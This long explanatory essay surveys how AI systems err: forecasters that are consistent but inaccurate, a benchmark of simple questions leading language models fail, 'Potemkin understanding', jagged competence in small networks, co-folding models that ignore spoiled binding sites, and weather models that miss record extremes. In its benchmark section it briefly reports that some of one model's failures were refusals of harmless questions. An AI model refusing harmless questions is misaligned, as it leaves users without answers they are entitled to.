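Making forecasts more consistent may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions to make them agree better. This made it more consistent on the rules they targeted, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a similar correction that raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of opposite statements but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. Training for accuracy doesn't fix every contradiction either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced consistency violations by 15% overall but made answers to opposite questions less consistent.

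Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They asked a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 a question along with several logically related ones. A smaller language model then read all the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised each forecast. This cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%, and averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved it by 6.6%. Without access to the reasoning, the smaller model improved the score by only 2.7%, so the reasoning seems to have contained evidence about which forecast to trust. The smaller model had also learned from past questions with known outcomes, so the method still depends on having some correct answers.

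### Errors that cause no contradiction

A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong or useless. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a program that has to choose among three labels. If it always gives each label a probability of 1/3 and each label's opposite 2/3, whatever the input, its answers are perfectly consistent but contain no information.

Real models make consistent mistakes too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of financial questions, for example with the options reordered or the question translated. They scored the consistency of a model's answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the answers were the same. When the score was below 0.8, the answer to the original question was wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 6% when the score was 0.8 or more. Inconsistency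 was therefore a useful warning, but the models were consistent so often that 60% of their wrong answers had scores of 0.8 or more. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model made the same mistake on every version. Comparing the two models would have missed many of these errors, because both were consistently wrong on 159 of the same questions. Chance alone would have produced only about 45 shared errors of any kind.

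Testers can also check only the relations they think of. KataGo should have given almost the same evaluation to the paired Go positions with broken and unbroken rings. Wang and colleagues knew to run this consistency check only because their adversary had already found the weakness.

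## Language models: elementary errors beside expert performance

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model and needed only one attempt. Six months later, several leading language models could not reliably count the coffee mugs in a picture. Anyone can catch that mistake by counting the mugs, without a consistency check.

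One question in Humanity's First Exam, the test by Google researchers used earlier to compare human and machine errors, shows a group of mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Unlike the adversarial images discussed earlier, these pictures have not been altered by an attacker.

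### Choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. From these and other examples, they listed 23 simple skills, such as counting objects, reordering a string of letters, and noticing that something never happened. They wrote new questions for each skill and kept only those that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that each question was easy to explain, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

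The researchers then expanded each question into a family by writing variants that changed names, clause order or picture layout, but not the logic or difficulty. They again kept only variants that at least one model had failed.

Next, four people tried each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. If two or more of them got it wrong, the researchers dropped the whole family. They also removed families with ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. Of 315 families, 136 remained, each with one original question and three variants, for a total of 544 questions.

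### From one correct answer to sixteen

Eighteen models answered every question six times. Most tests report only how often a single attempt is correct, but six attempts also show how steady a model is. If *c* of *n* attempts are correct, the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts includes at least one correct answer is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the chance that all *k* are correct is

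pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the attempts include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because most choices of four include the mistake.

The choice between pass@*k* and pass^*k* depends on the task. Someone looking for a proof can let a model try many times, check the results and keep one that works, so pass@*k* is the relevant figure. A company that uses a model to process invoices without checking the output needs every answer to be right, so it should look at pass^*k*.

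The exam's main measure is family pass^4, the chance that a model correctly answers all four questions in a family on each of four attempts. A model that gets each answer right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶).

| Model | Single attempts correct | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
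| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score of the 18 models and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the lowest. Because there are only 136 families, the figures in the last column are uncertain by about four percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and seven for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the failures by Anthropic's models were refusals of harmless questions or responses that reached a length limit before giving an answer. Counting those cases as correct would raise Claude Fable 5.2's score to 76.9%.

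GPT-6.2 Astra got a few questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time. Because its errors were concentrated in this way, it did much better than it would have with random errors. At 97.8% accuracy per answer, random errors would have let it get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored about 34% with random errors instead of 73.7%.

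Asking a model the same question again therefore exposes only some of its errors. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and repeated attempts would expose those. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they nearly always get at least one of the 16 answers right. This conclusion seems too strong. One correct answer in 16 attempts at four different questions is weak evidence of ability, and a model that fails a question six times out of six may well be unable to answer it, even if it can answer the variants.

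### What the models get wrong

Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In these, the models mostly misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). They repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Many of the wrong answers were close, including more than half of the miscounts. These figures are approximate because Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sort the errors. Gemini 4 Carbon, another model tested, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

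More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Most current models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and users can set how much effort goes into this. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Object-counting scores rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points across all 18 models. Extra effort may only build on the original misjudgement, as with KataGo's search.

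In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar question instead of the one it was asked. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of research on such errors, reports that models often stick to learned patterns when the context has changed. It attributes this partly to training, because language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, which rewards completing familiar patterns more than deliberate reasoning.

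Newer models do not necessarily improve on every kind of question. *BrainBench* (2026) tested common sense with 20 types of question. On those about negations and exceptions, the old and small GPT-4o Mini scored highest (73%), while GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored lowest (47%).

### Which of these errors are alien

Many of the mistakes look human when taken one at a time. People lose count too, and the volunteers in the exam also made some strange errors. Three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and three out of four added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

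The models' errors follow a less human pattern. The correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy reflects some sharp reversals. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for the models. Even in the final set of questions, the models did no better on those that all four volunteers solved (89% correct) than on those that one volunteer missed (93%).

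A person who lacks a skill will fail all four near-copies in a family of questions that need it, but models' failures on near-copies were only weakly linked. Among the 12 best models, family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than they would have been if the failures were independent.

However, different models tend to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It accounted for 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of the failures. Something in these questions misleads models from three competing companies, which limits how well one model can catch another's mistakes.

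Kelly and colleagues did not work out what makes these questions hard. They checked by hand that the variant 15 models got wrong had a clear answer and the same logic as the others. But the volunteers answered only original questions, so nobody knows how many people would have got the variant wrong.

### How people compare

The volunteers got 90.8% of the surviving original questions right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on single attempts across the full exam. The best models therefore err less often than a person working alone without a calculator, even on questions the researchers chose because people find them easy.

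The selection of questions also favoured people. They got 80.3% right on the original questions of all 315 families, and their score rose because the researchers discarded questions that at least half of the volunteers had failed. Every remaining question was one that at least one model had got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models in the exam came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of the scores don't simply repeat the failures used to select the questions. The new models may still share weaknesses with older models from the same companies.

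The 92.4% for all 16 answers can't be compared with human performance, because each volunteer answered a question only once and never saw the variants. If people made independent slips at the rate measured here, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who has understood a question is unlikely to slip at random on its near-copies. Nobody can tell whether the best model is more or less consistent than people until people are tested on whole families of variants.

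The scores also don't measure how often a model will fail on everyday questions, since the exam consists of questions that some model had already failed. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who find more tasks that leading models still fail.

### Why an exam can mislead

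A model's success on one question only weakly predicts its success on a near-copy, which makes exams harder to interpret because they test only a sample of possible questions. A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands haiku, poems of five, seven and five syllables, usually asks only for a definition and perhaps an example. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examine why relying on so few answers is reasonable for people and whether it is for models.

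The proposed explanation is that people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. Examiners design questions around such misunderstandings.

Let *X* be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones.

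A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of items from *X* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every item in *S* is equal to *f*\*. Every mistaken interpretation a person could have therefore gives at least one wrong answer on *S*, so a person who gets all the keystone questions right must have understood the concept.

This guarantee does not cover interpretations outside *F*ₕ. A model might have one that matches *f*\* on every keystone question but is wrong elsewhere. It would then pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the facades of Potemkin villages. Exams written for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

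In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When it then had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and when asked, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize the mistake would be unlikely to make it.

A model's exam score predicts how well it will do on more questions of the same kind. People make a mistake when they also treat the score as evidence of how well the model can use the tested concept in other ways, as they would with a student.

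### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave that model three kinds of task: deciding whether an example fitted the concept, writing an example that met certain conditions, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit.

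The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. A model that guessed would classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the classifications were wrong. The other two figures are ordinary error rates. Results varied a good deal between models, and in the writing task they ranged from 23% wrong for Claude 3.5 to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

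*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never measured how often this happens. It also argues that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. That criticism is fair for the classification rate, but the post halves all three rates, so its 20% figure for writing and editing is too low. Its author still thinks the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would make fewer errors.

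Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed did only slightly better on further examples. For the comparison with people, however, the researchers rely on examples of mistakes that they judge no one who understood the concept would make. The error rates show a gap between defining and applying a concept, but without human scores they don't show how much of that gap is alien rather than shared with people.

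Another test, similar to the consistency checks used on chess engines, had a model write something that was, or was not, an example of a concept, and then judge its own text in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. So some models apply a concept one way when writing and another way when judging, rather than consistently applying one mistaken idea of it.

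A further test gave a different ranking. Each model answered an exam question correctly, wrote related questions, answered those, and then graded the answers. To catch models that mark every answer correct, the researchers also had them write and grade slightly wrong answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong or contradictory about 33% of the time and GPT-4o's about 23%. In one example from the paper, a model correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins but failed to confirm that answer when grading it. The contradiction proves an error, but many people who can identify second cousins would also struggle with third cousins.

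### The same gap in newer models

All the models in that study are now old, and nobody appears to have published a replication on current ones. Other tests have found similar gaps in somewhat newer models.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested whether three models could work out the rules of imaginary physical worlds and then apply them. Claude Opus 4.7 stated the rules correctly in all five of its trials, but in two it dropped or distorted a rule when rewriting them in a form it could apply. Failures by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were mostly at other stages. Across the three models, only 6 of 15 trials succeeded at every stage. Five trials per model are too few to estimate how often models state a rule correctly but then fail to use it.

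A larger gap appears in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which tested whether models can use what they know about other minds. On one set of questions, a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but it got only 27.5% right when it had to use such information to predict or judge what the characters did. On another set, every model's gap was below nine percentage points, so the result depends heavily on the questions. Worked examples raised the Llama model's score from 27.5% to 40.0%, and another method raised it to 51.7%, so the model already had at least some of the ability it had failed to show.

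*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless the question prompts it to, or represent the relevant information internally without connecting it to what it does. The improvement from worked examples favours the idea that models need prompting, but doesn't rule out a missing connection. The paper notes that people have this trouble too, since many who know the rules of chess can't play out several moves in their heads.

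### A small network with uneven knowledge

"Jagged competence" means good average performance combined with failures on particular inputs. In a large language model, it is hard to find out what information a task requires, and harder still to find out whether the model has that information and uses it. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore built a game in which all three are known exactly.

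In each round of the game, a network receives a board with four weights, each placed in one of five slots. The lower level of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper level is to predict what kind of board comes next, and only slot 1 matters for this. A board is low if its slot 1 total is 12 or less, high if the total is 24 or more, and neutral if it is in between.

A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. To predict well, the network has to judge slot 1 correctly and keep track of the switch.

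Tsiokos trained small networks on the predictions alone, without giving them the totals, and then fitted a probe, a simple program that estimates a given quantity from a network's internal activity. Training had organised this activity around the part of the lower level needed for the predictions. The probe got the slot 1 total right on 26% to 37% of boards before the networks were trained and on 97% to 98% afterwards. For the other four slots, which did not affect the prediction, its success rate fell from 24–37% to 5–10%.

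Their average prediction error was at most 3% of the limit Tsiokos had set for passing. But Tsiokos also tested them on sequences of a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral boards. On these, the worst predictions were about as far off as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. Eight neutral boards in a row occur by chance only about once in 65,000 tries, so failures on such long sequences hardly affect the average.

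Later runs included such sequences in training, and Tsiokos tested those networks on all 24,435 possible boards. Three of the networks misjudged 58, 328 and 87 boards respectively. More than 90% of these boards had a slot 1 total within one unit of a cutoff, where a small error can change the category. Misjudged boards did not explain all the large errors, as Tsiokos examined 42 sequences with large errors and could not identify a cause for 19 of them.

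The next experiments tested separately whether a network had information and whether it used that information. Tsiokos trained networks to report the slot totals and make predictions, but at first did not feed the reported totals into the prediction. Three such networks misjudged 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos connected the two parts, with the same training data, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39. Errors also depended on the format of the totals. When correct totals were supplied from outside, networks misjudged 0, 0 and 2 boards if each possible total had its own input, but 317, 121 and 10 if the totals were given as fractions.

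Further training could also destroy what a network had learned. Tsiokos took three networks that calculated every total correctly and trained them on prediction alone. After a single update, they got all five totals right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 sample boards. Much smaller updates did far less damage, and preventing the prediction training from affecting the part of the network that calculated the totals avoided the damage.

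These results make it plausible that a missing connection is why a model can define a concept correctly and then give a wrong example. They also suggest that gaps in the training data can't fully explain jagged competence, because changing only the connection changed the number of errors. But the experiment used one kind of game and networks with about 40,000 parameters, whereas language models often have billions. There were only three networks in each condition, and their results sometimes differed widely. Tsiokos also developed the theory that inspired the experiment. A language model might fail for the same reasons, but showing this would require finding a piece of information the model needs, checking that the model has it, and then changing whether it reaches the answer.

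## Protein and weather models: accurate predictions that break physical rules

In some sciences, models that learn only from data now predict better than programs built on physical laws. Specialists know these laws, so they can often say how a change should affect a molecule or a storm, even if they can't easily calculate the exact result. Researchers have used this knowledge to test whether the models learned the laws or only patterns that usually go with them.

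### Predicting where a drug sits

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Many drugs are small molecules that work by settling into a binding site, which is a pocket in a protein. Chemists want to know exactly how a molecule sits there because this helps them decide which parts of the molecule to change.

AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which means it predicts a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule together. It takes in the protein's amino acid sequence and the molecule's chemical structure, and it outputs coordinates for every atom. A prediction usually counts as correct if the molecule's atoms are within about 2 ångströms of their experimentally measured positions, slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

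*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) summarises results on PoseBusters, a standard test. AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules correctly when it had to find the protein pocket where each molecule binds, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When testers supplied the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 placed more than 93% correctly, while AutoDock Vina, a widely used program based on physical formulas, placed about 60% correctly.

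### Spoiling the binding site

Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They changed proteins' binding sites so drastically that the molecules that normally bind there should no longer fit or stay attached, then checked whether the predictions changed.

The researchers' main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a tail of negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold it in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains come closest to ATP, in three different ways.

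Glycine has almost no side chain, so replacing all 11 amino acids with glycine removes most of what holds ATP. Phenylalanine has a bulky, oily ring, and 11 of these rings should fill the pocket and push out a charged molecule like ATP. The third version replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

To check their expectations, the researchers also ran long physical simulations in which ATP could move in and out of the pocket.

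| Replacement | Chance that ATP is in the pocket, from simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | ATP in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | ATP still fully inside (RoseTTAFold, Chai-1) or shifted but still drawn to the pocket |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP in the original pocket, with little change |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks. ATP also touches the protein's backbone, which the replacements leave intact, so it could plausibly stay in place. That explanation does not apply to the other two changes. Several of the predictions for those changes had overlapping atoms, which no chemist who could otherwise place molecules this accurately would accept.

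The CDK2 complex was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test on a complex that was not, the protein MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule. Three of the four models placed the molecule correctly at first and barely moved it after each change. The fourth, RoseTTAFold, never placed it correctly.

They then applied the three changes to 285 complexes from a standard collection, using only AlphaFold 3. After each change, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. AlphaFold 3 also rates its confidence out of 100. Among predictions rated above 80, 78% had the molecule in its original position before the changes, and 42% to 52% still did afterwards. The model therefore reacts to the changes in many cases, but a fairly high confidence score doesn't rule out the error.

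Changing the small molecule gave more varied results. The researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should have repelled. RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 barely moved the molecule, even at a charge of +3. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the tail partly out of the pocket but left the other end in place.

In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in the pocket. AlphaFold 3 moved glucose out gradually, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first addition. Masters and colleagues count Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still in the pocket 81% of the time. A second methyl group cut that to 6%.

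### Why the molecule stays

In the journal's published *Peer Review File* (2025), one reviewer objected that the failure was unsurprising because developers built these models for pairs known to bind. The training structures come from experiments that captured molecules bound to proteins, so they contain almost no examples of failed binding. The models must always place the molecule somewhere, so they cannot indicate that it doesn't bind. But they could place it elsewhere on the protein's surface, and the task doesn't require atoms to overlap.

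Another possible cause is that most of these models look up related proteins and known structures before predicting. If 11 amino acids in a long chain change, the search will probably still find the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same. The researchers replied that Chai-1 fails even though it does not use this evolutionary information.

The reviewer who raised that point also argued that users would know not to trust the predictions for the altered complexes, because their confidence scores had fallen below 90. But according to the researchers, fewer than 5% of AlphaFold 3's predictions for the 285 unaltered complexes reached 90, although about 80% were correct. A user who discarded everything below 90 would therefore lose most of the correct predictions.

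Memorisation explains part of the failure. *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* tested four leading models on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff, and concluded that they largely memorise how ligands sit in proteins. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes accuracy falling almost linearly as complexes become less similar to the training data.

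Walters also ran Boltz-1 on 16 proteins, chosen by researchers at AstraZeneca, that have two known pockets, a main one and a less common one. Boltz-1 placed most of the molecules from the main pocket correctly, but it put most of the others more than 10 ångströms from their true position. The correct structures were probably in the training data, so a model that recalled each structure would have got both kinds right. It seems more likely that Boltz-1 had learned which pocket is usually occupied, a case of the shortcut learning found in image classifiers.

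The same tendency could explain the MEK1 result. MEK1 and CDK2 are both kinases, a large family of proteins with similar ATP pockets, so a model could place the molecule correctly without having been trained on that particular complex.

These models have still learned some physics. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the full range of shapes, including rare ones, that a newer model, Boltz-2, can generate for several proteins. The model reproduced realistic shape changes but was biased towards shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. *Boltz-1 as a force field* investigates whether the networks' design and training objective, and not only the data, make physical laws hard to learn.

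In the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill favors building physical and chemical laws into future models. Some developers have moved in this direction. Genesis (2026) combines a co-folding model with a partly physics-based ranking of candidate answers, and reports success on 78% of a recent test when counting the best of 25 attempts. Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, reports that its successor predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods. These results measure accuracy and do not show whether either system would move ATP out of a blocked pocket.

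Adding physics may not help if the physics is too crude. In the *Peer Review File*, Masters and colleagues report that a quick energy calculation predicted that ATP would bind more tightly in the pocket full of phenylalanine than in the original one. Only the long simulations gave chemically sensible results, and these required too much computation to run on all 285 complexes.

### Hiding the strongest storms

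AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and most use its data from 1979 onward. A model typically takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later, then uses its own output to predict the next six hours, and so on. Traditional models instead solve the equations that govern air, heat and moisture.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained only on weaker storms could forecast the strongest ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The same laws govern weak and strong tropical cyclones, so a model that had learned those laws should be able to forecast both.

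The team retrained an AI model, FourCastNet, after removing every moment when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above was active anywhere in the world. This removed a quarter of the training data. For comparison, they trained some copies on all the data and others with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version because chance affects how training turns out.

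Hurricane Lee reached Category 5 in 2023 after its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm, and the researchers set their threshold for Category 5 at 970 hectopascals. Almost all the forecasts by models trained on strong storms went below that threshold, though about a day late. The models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen, with its pressure never falling below 980 hectopascals. Their forecasts showed a moderate Category 3 storm and contained no sign of the error.

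The results were similar across all 20 Category 5 storms in the test. When a forecast began after the storm had already passed the strongest level in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet this model was about as good as the others at forecasting storm tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather, so its ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem. Having less training data does not explain the failure, since models trained without a random quarter of the data did well.

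The model could transfer what it had learned between oceans. When the researchers removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than the model trained without strong storms from any ocean. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on the full data. Powerful storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their central pressure can be just as low. Those storms get their energy in a different way, so their winds and pressure are related differently.

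Sun and colleagues also tested a physical rule. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

*g* · ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *f* · *V*

Here *V* is the speed of the circling wind at distance *r* from the centre, *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *g* is the strength of gravity, and *f* depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The left side is the inward pull from low pressure at the centre, and the right side is the outward effect of moving in a circle on a rotating planet.

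The storms in ERA5 obey this rule, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. The version trained on all the storms forecast the strength of the strong ones far better than the version trained without them, yet both broke the rule about equally badly. Breaking the rule therefore can't be the main reason the second version missed the strong storms. It more likely missed them because it had no examples of comparable strength to learn from.

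### Forecasting records

The withheld-cyclone test used one fairly old model and one kind of weather. To see whether AI models have trouble with unprecedented weather in general, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026) collected every temperature and wind reading in 2018 and 2020 that broke the record for its place and month. This gave 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone.

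Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors on average weather than the leading physics-based model, HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a reading broke the record, as if the old record loosely limited their forecasts.

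Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this compares two kinds of forecast. HRES simulates one way the weather could develop, whereas the three AI models learned to minimise their squared error, which pushes them towards an average of the possibilities. Suppose a town's record is 38°C, and there is a 30% chance of 40°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 34°C. Even a model that knew these chances exactly would minimise its expected squared error by forecasting the average, 35.8°C, which is below the record.

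They therefore compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced that share to 9% to 16% for the physics-based ensemble, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the AI models still had better overall scores.

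Even the older models contain more information about extremes than their single forecasts suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used past forecasts and outcomes to turn each forecast into a range of probabilities. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record levels.

Later evidence on heat goes against Zhang and colleagues' expectation that ensembles would have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history. The evidence on tropical cyclones is more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds.

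A newer model has reduced that weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a database of past cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event.

None of these results shows that a model can forecast storms stronger than any it has seen. A storm that sets a local record may be ordinary elsewhere, so the model may have trained on equally strong storms in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, when about 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and AIFS,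 the European Centre's AI model, both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

The training data included similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers think the models applied what they had learned from those storms to Dubai, a process they call translocation. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain. This agrees with the transfer between oceans in the cyclone test. WeatherNext Cyclones could also learn from very strong past storms, so its success doesn't show whether a model trained only on weaker cyclones can forecast strong ones, which is what the withheld-cyclone test examined.

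### Tests based on known causes

Both the binding-site and the cyclone tests made a change and used physical theory to work out what a model that had learned the laws should then predict. The checks on chess engines instead look for contradictions between answers, and often can't show which answer is wrong. With CDK2, experiments had already confirmed the original position of ATP, so the error had to be in the prediction for the altered pocket. Co-folding models can ignore changes that should alter their predictions, which is the reverse of the fault in image classifiers that react to irrelevant changes.

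The cyclone test altered the training data instead of the input, so it also gives some evidence about the cause of the failure. But it takes a lot of computing power. The team trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, and each took about a week on four advanced AI chips. Newer models need much more computing power to train, which may be why the test covers only FourCastNet.

Changing the input takes less work, and weather models have passed at least one such test. Sun and colleagues describe work by Hakim and Masanam, who altered the starting weather with small, localised disturbances unlike anything in the training data. The AI models predicted the atmosphere's response well. They may therefore have learned a good deal about how weather develops, but still be unable to apply it reliably to storms of unfamiliar strength.

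These tests are no more reliable than the theory behind them. Masters and colleagues had no laboratory evidence that the altered molecules fail to bind, and their simulations contradicted simple expectations in two cases, the glycine pocket and glucose with one methyl group.

### Whether the weather failure is alien

When a weather model underestimates a storm stronger than any in its training data, the mistake looks like ordinary extrapolation error. A person who knew no physics and had learned to forecast only from maps of weaker storms might well make the same mistake. People also tend to be unprepared for disasters larger than any they remember.

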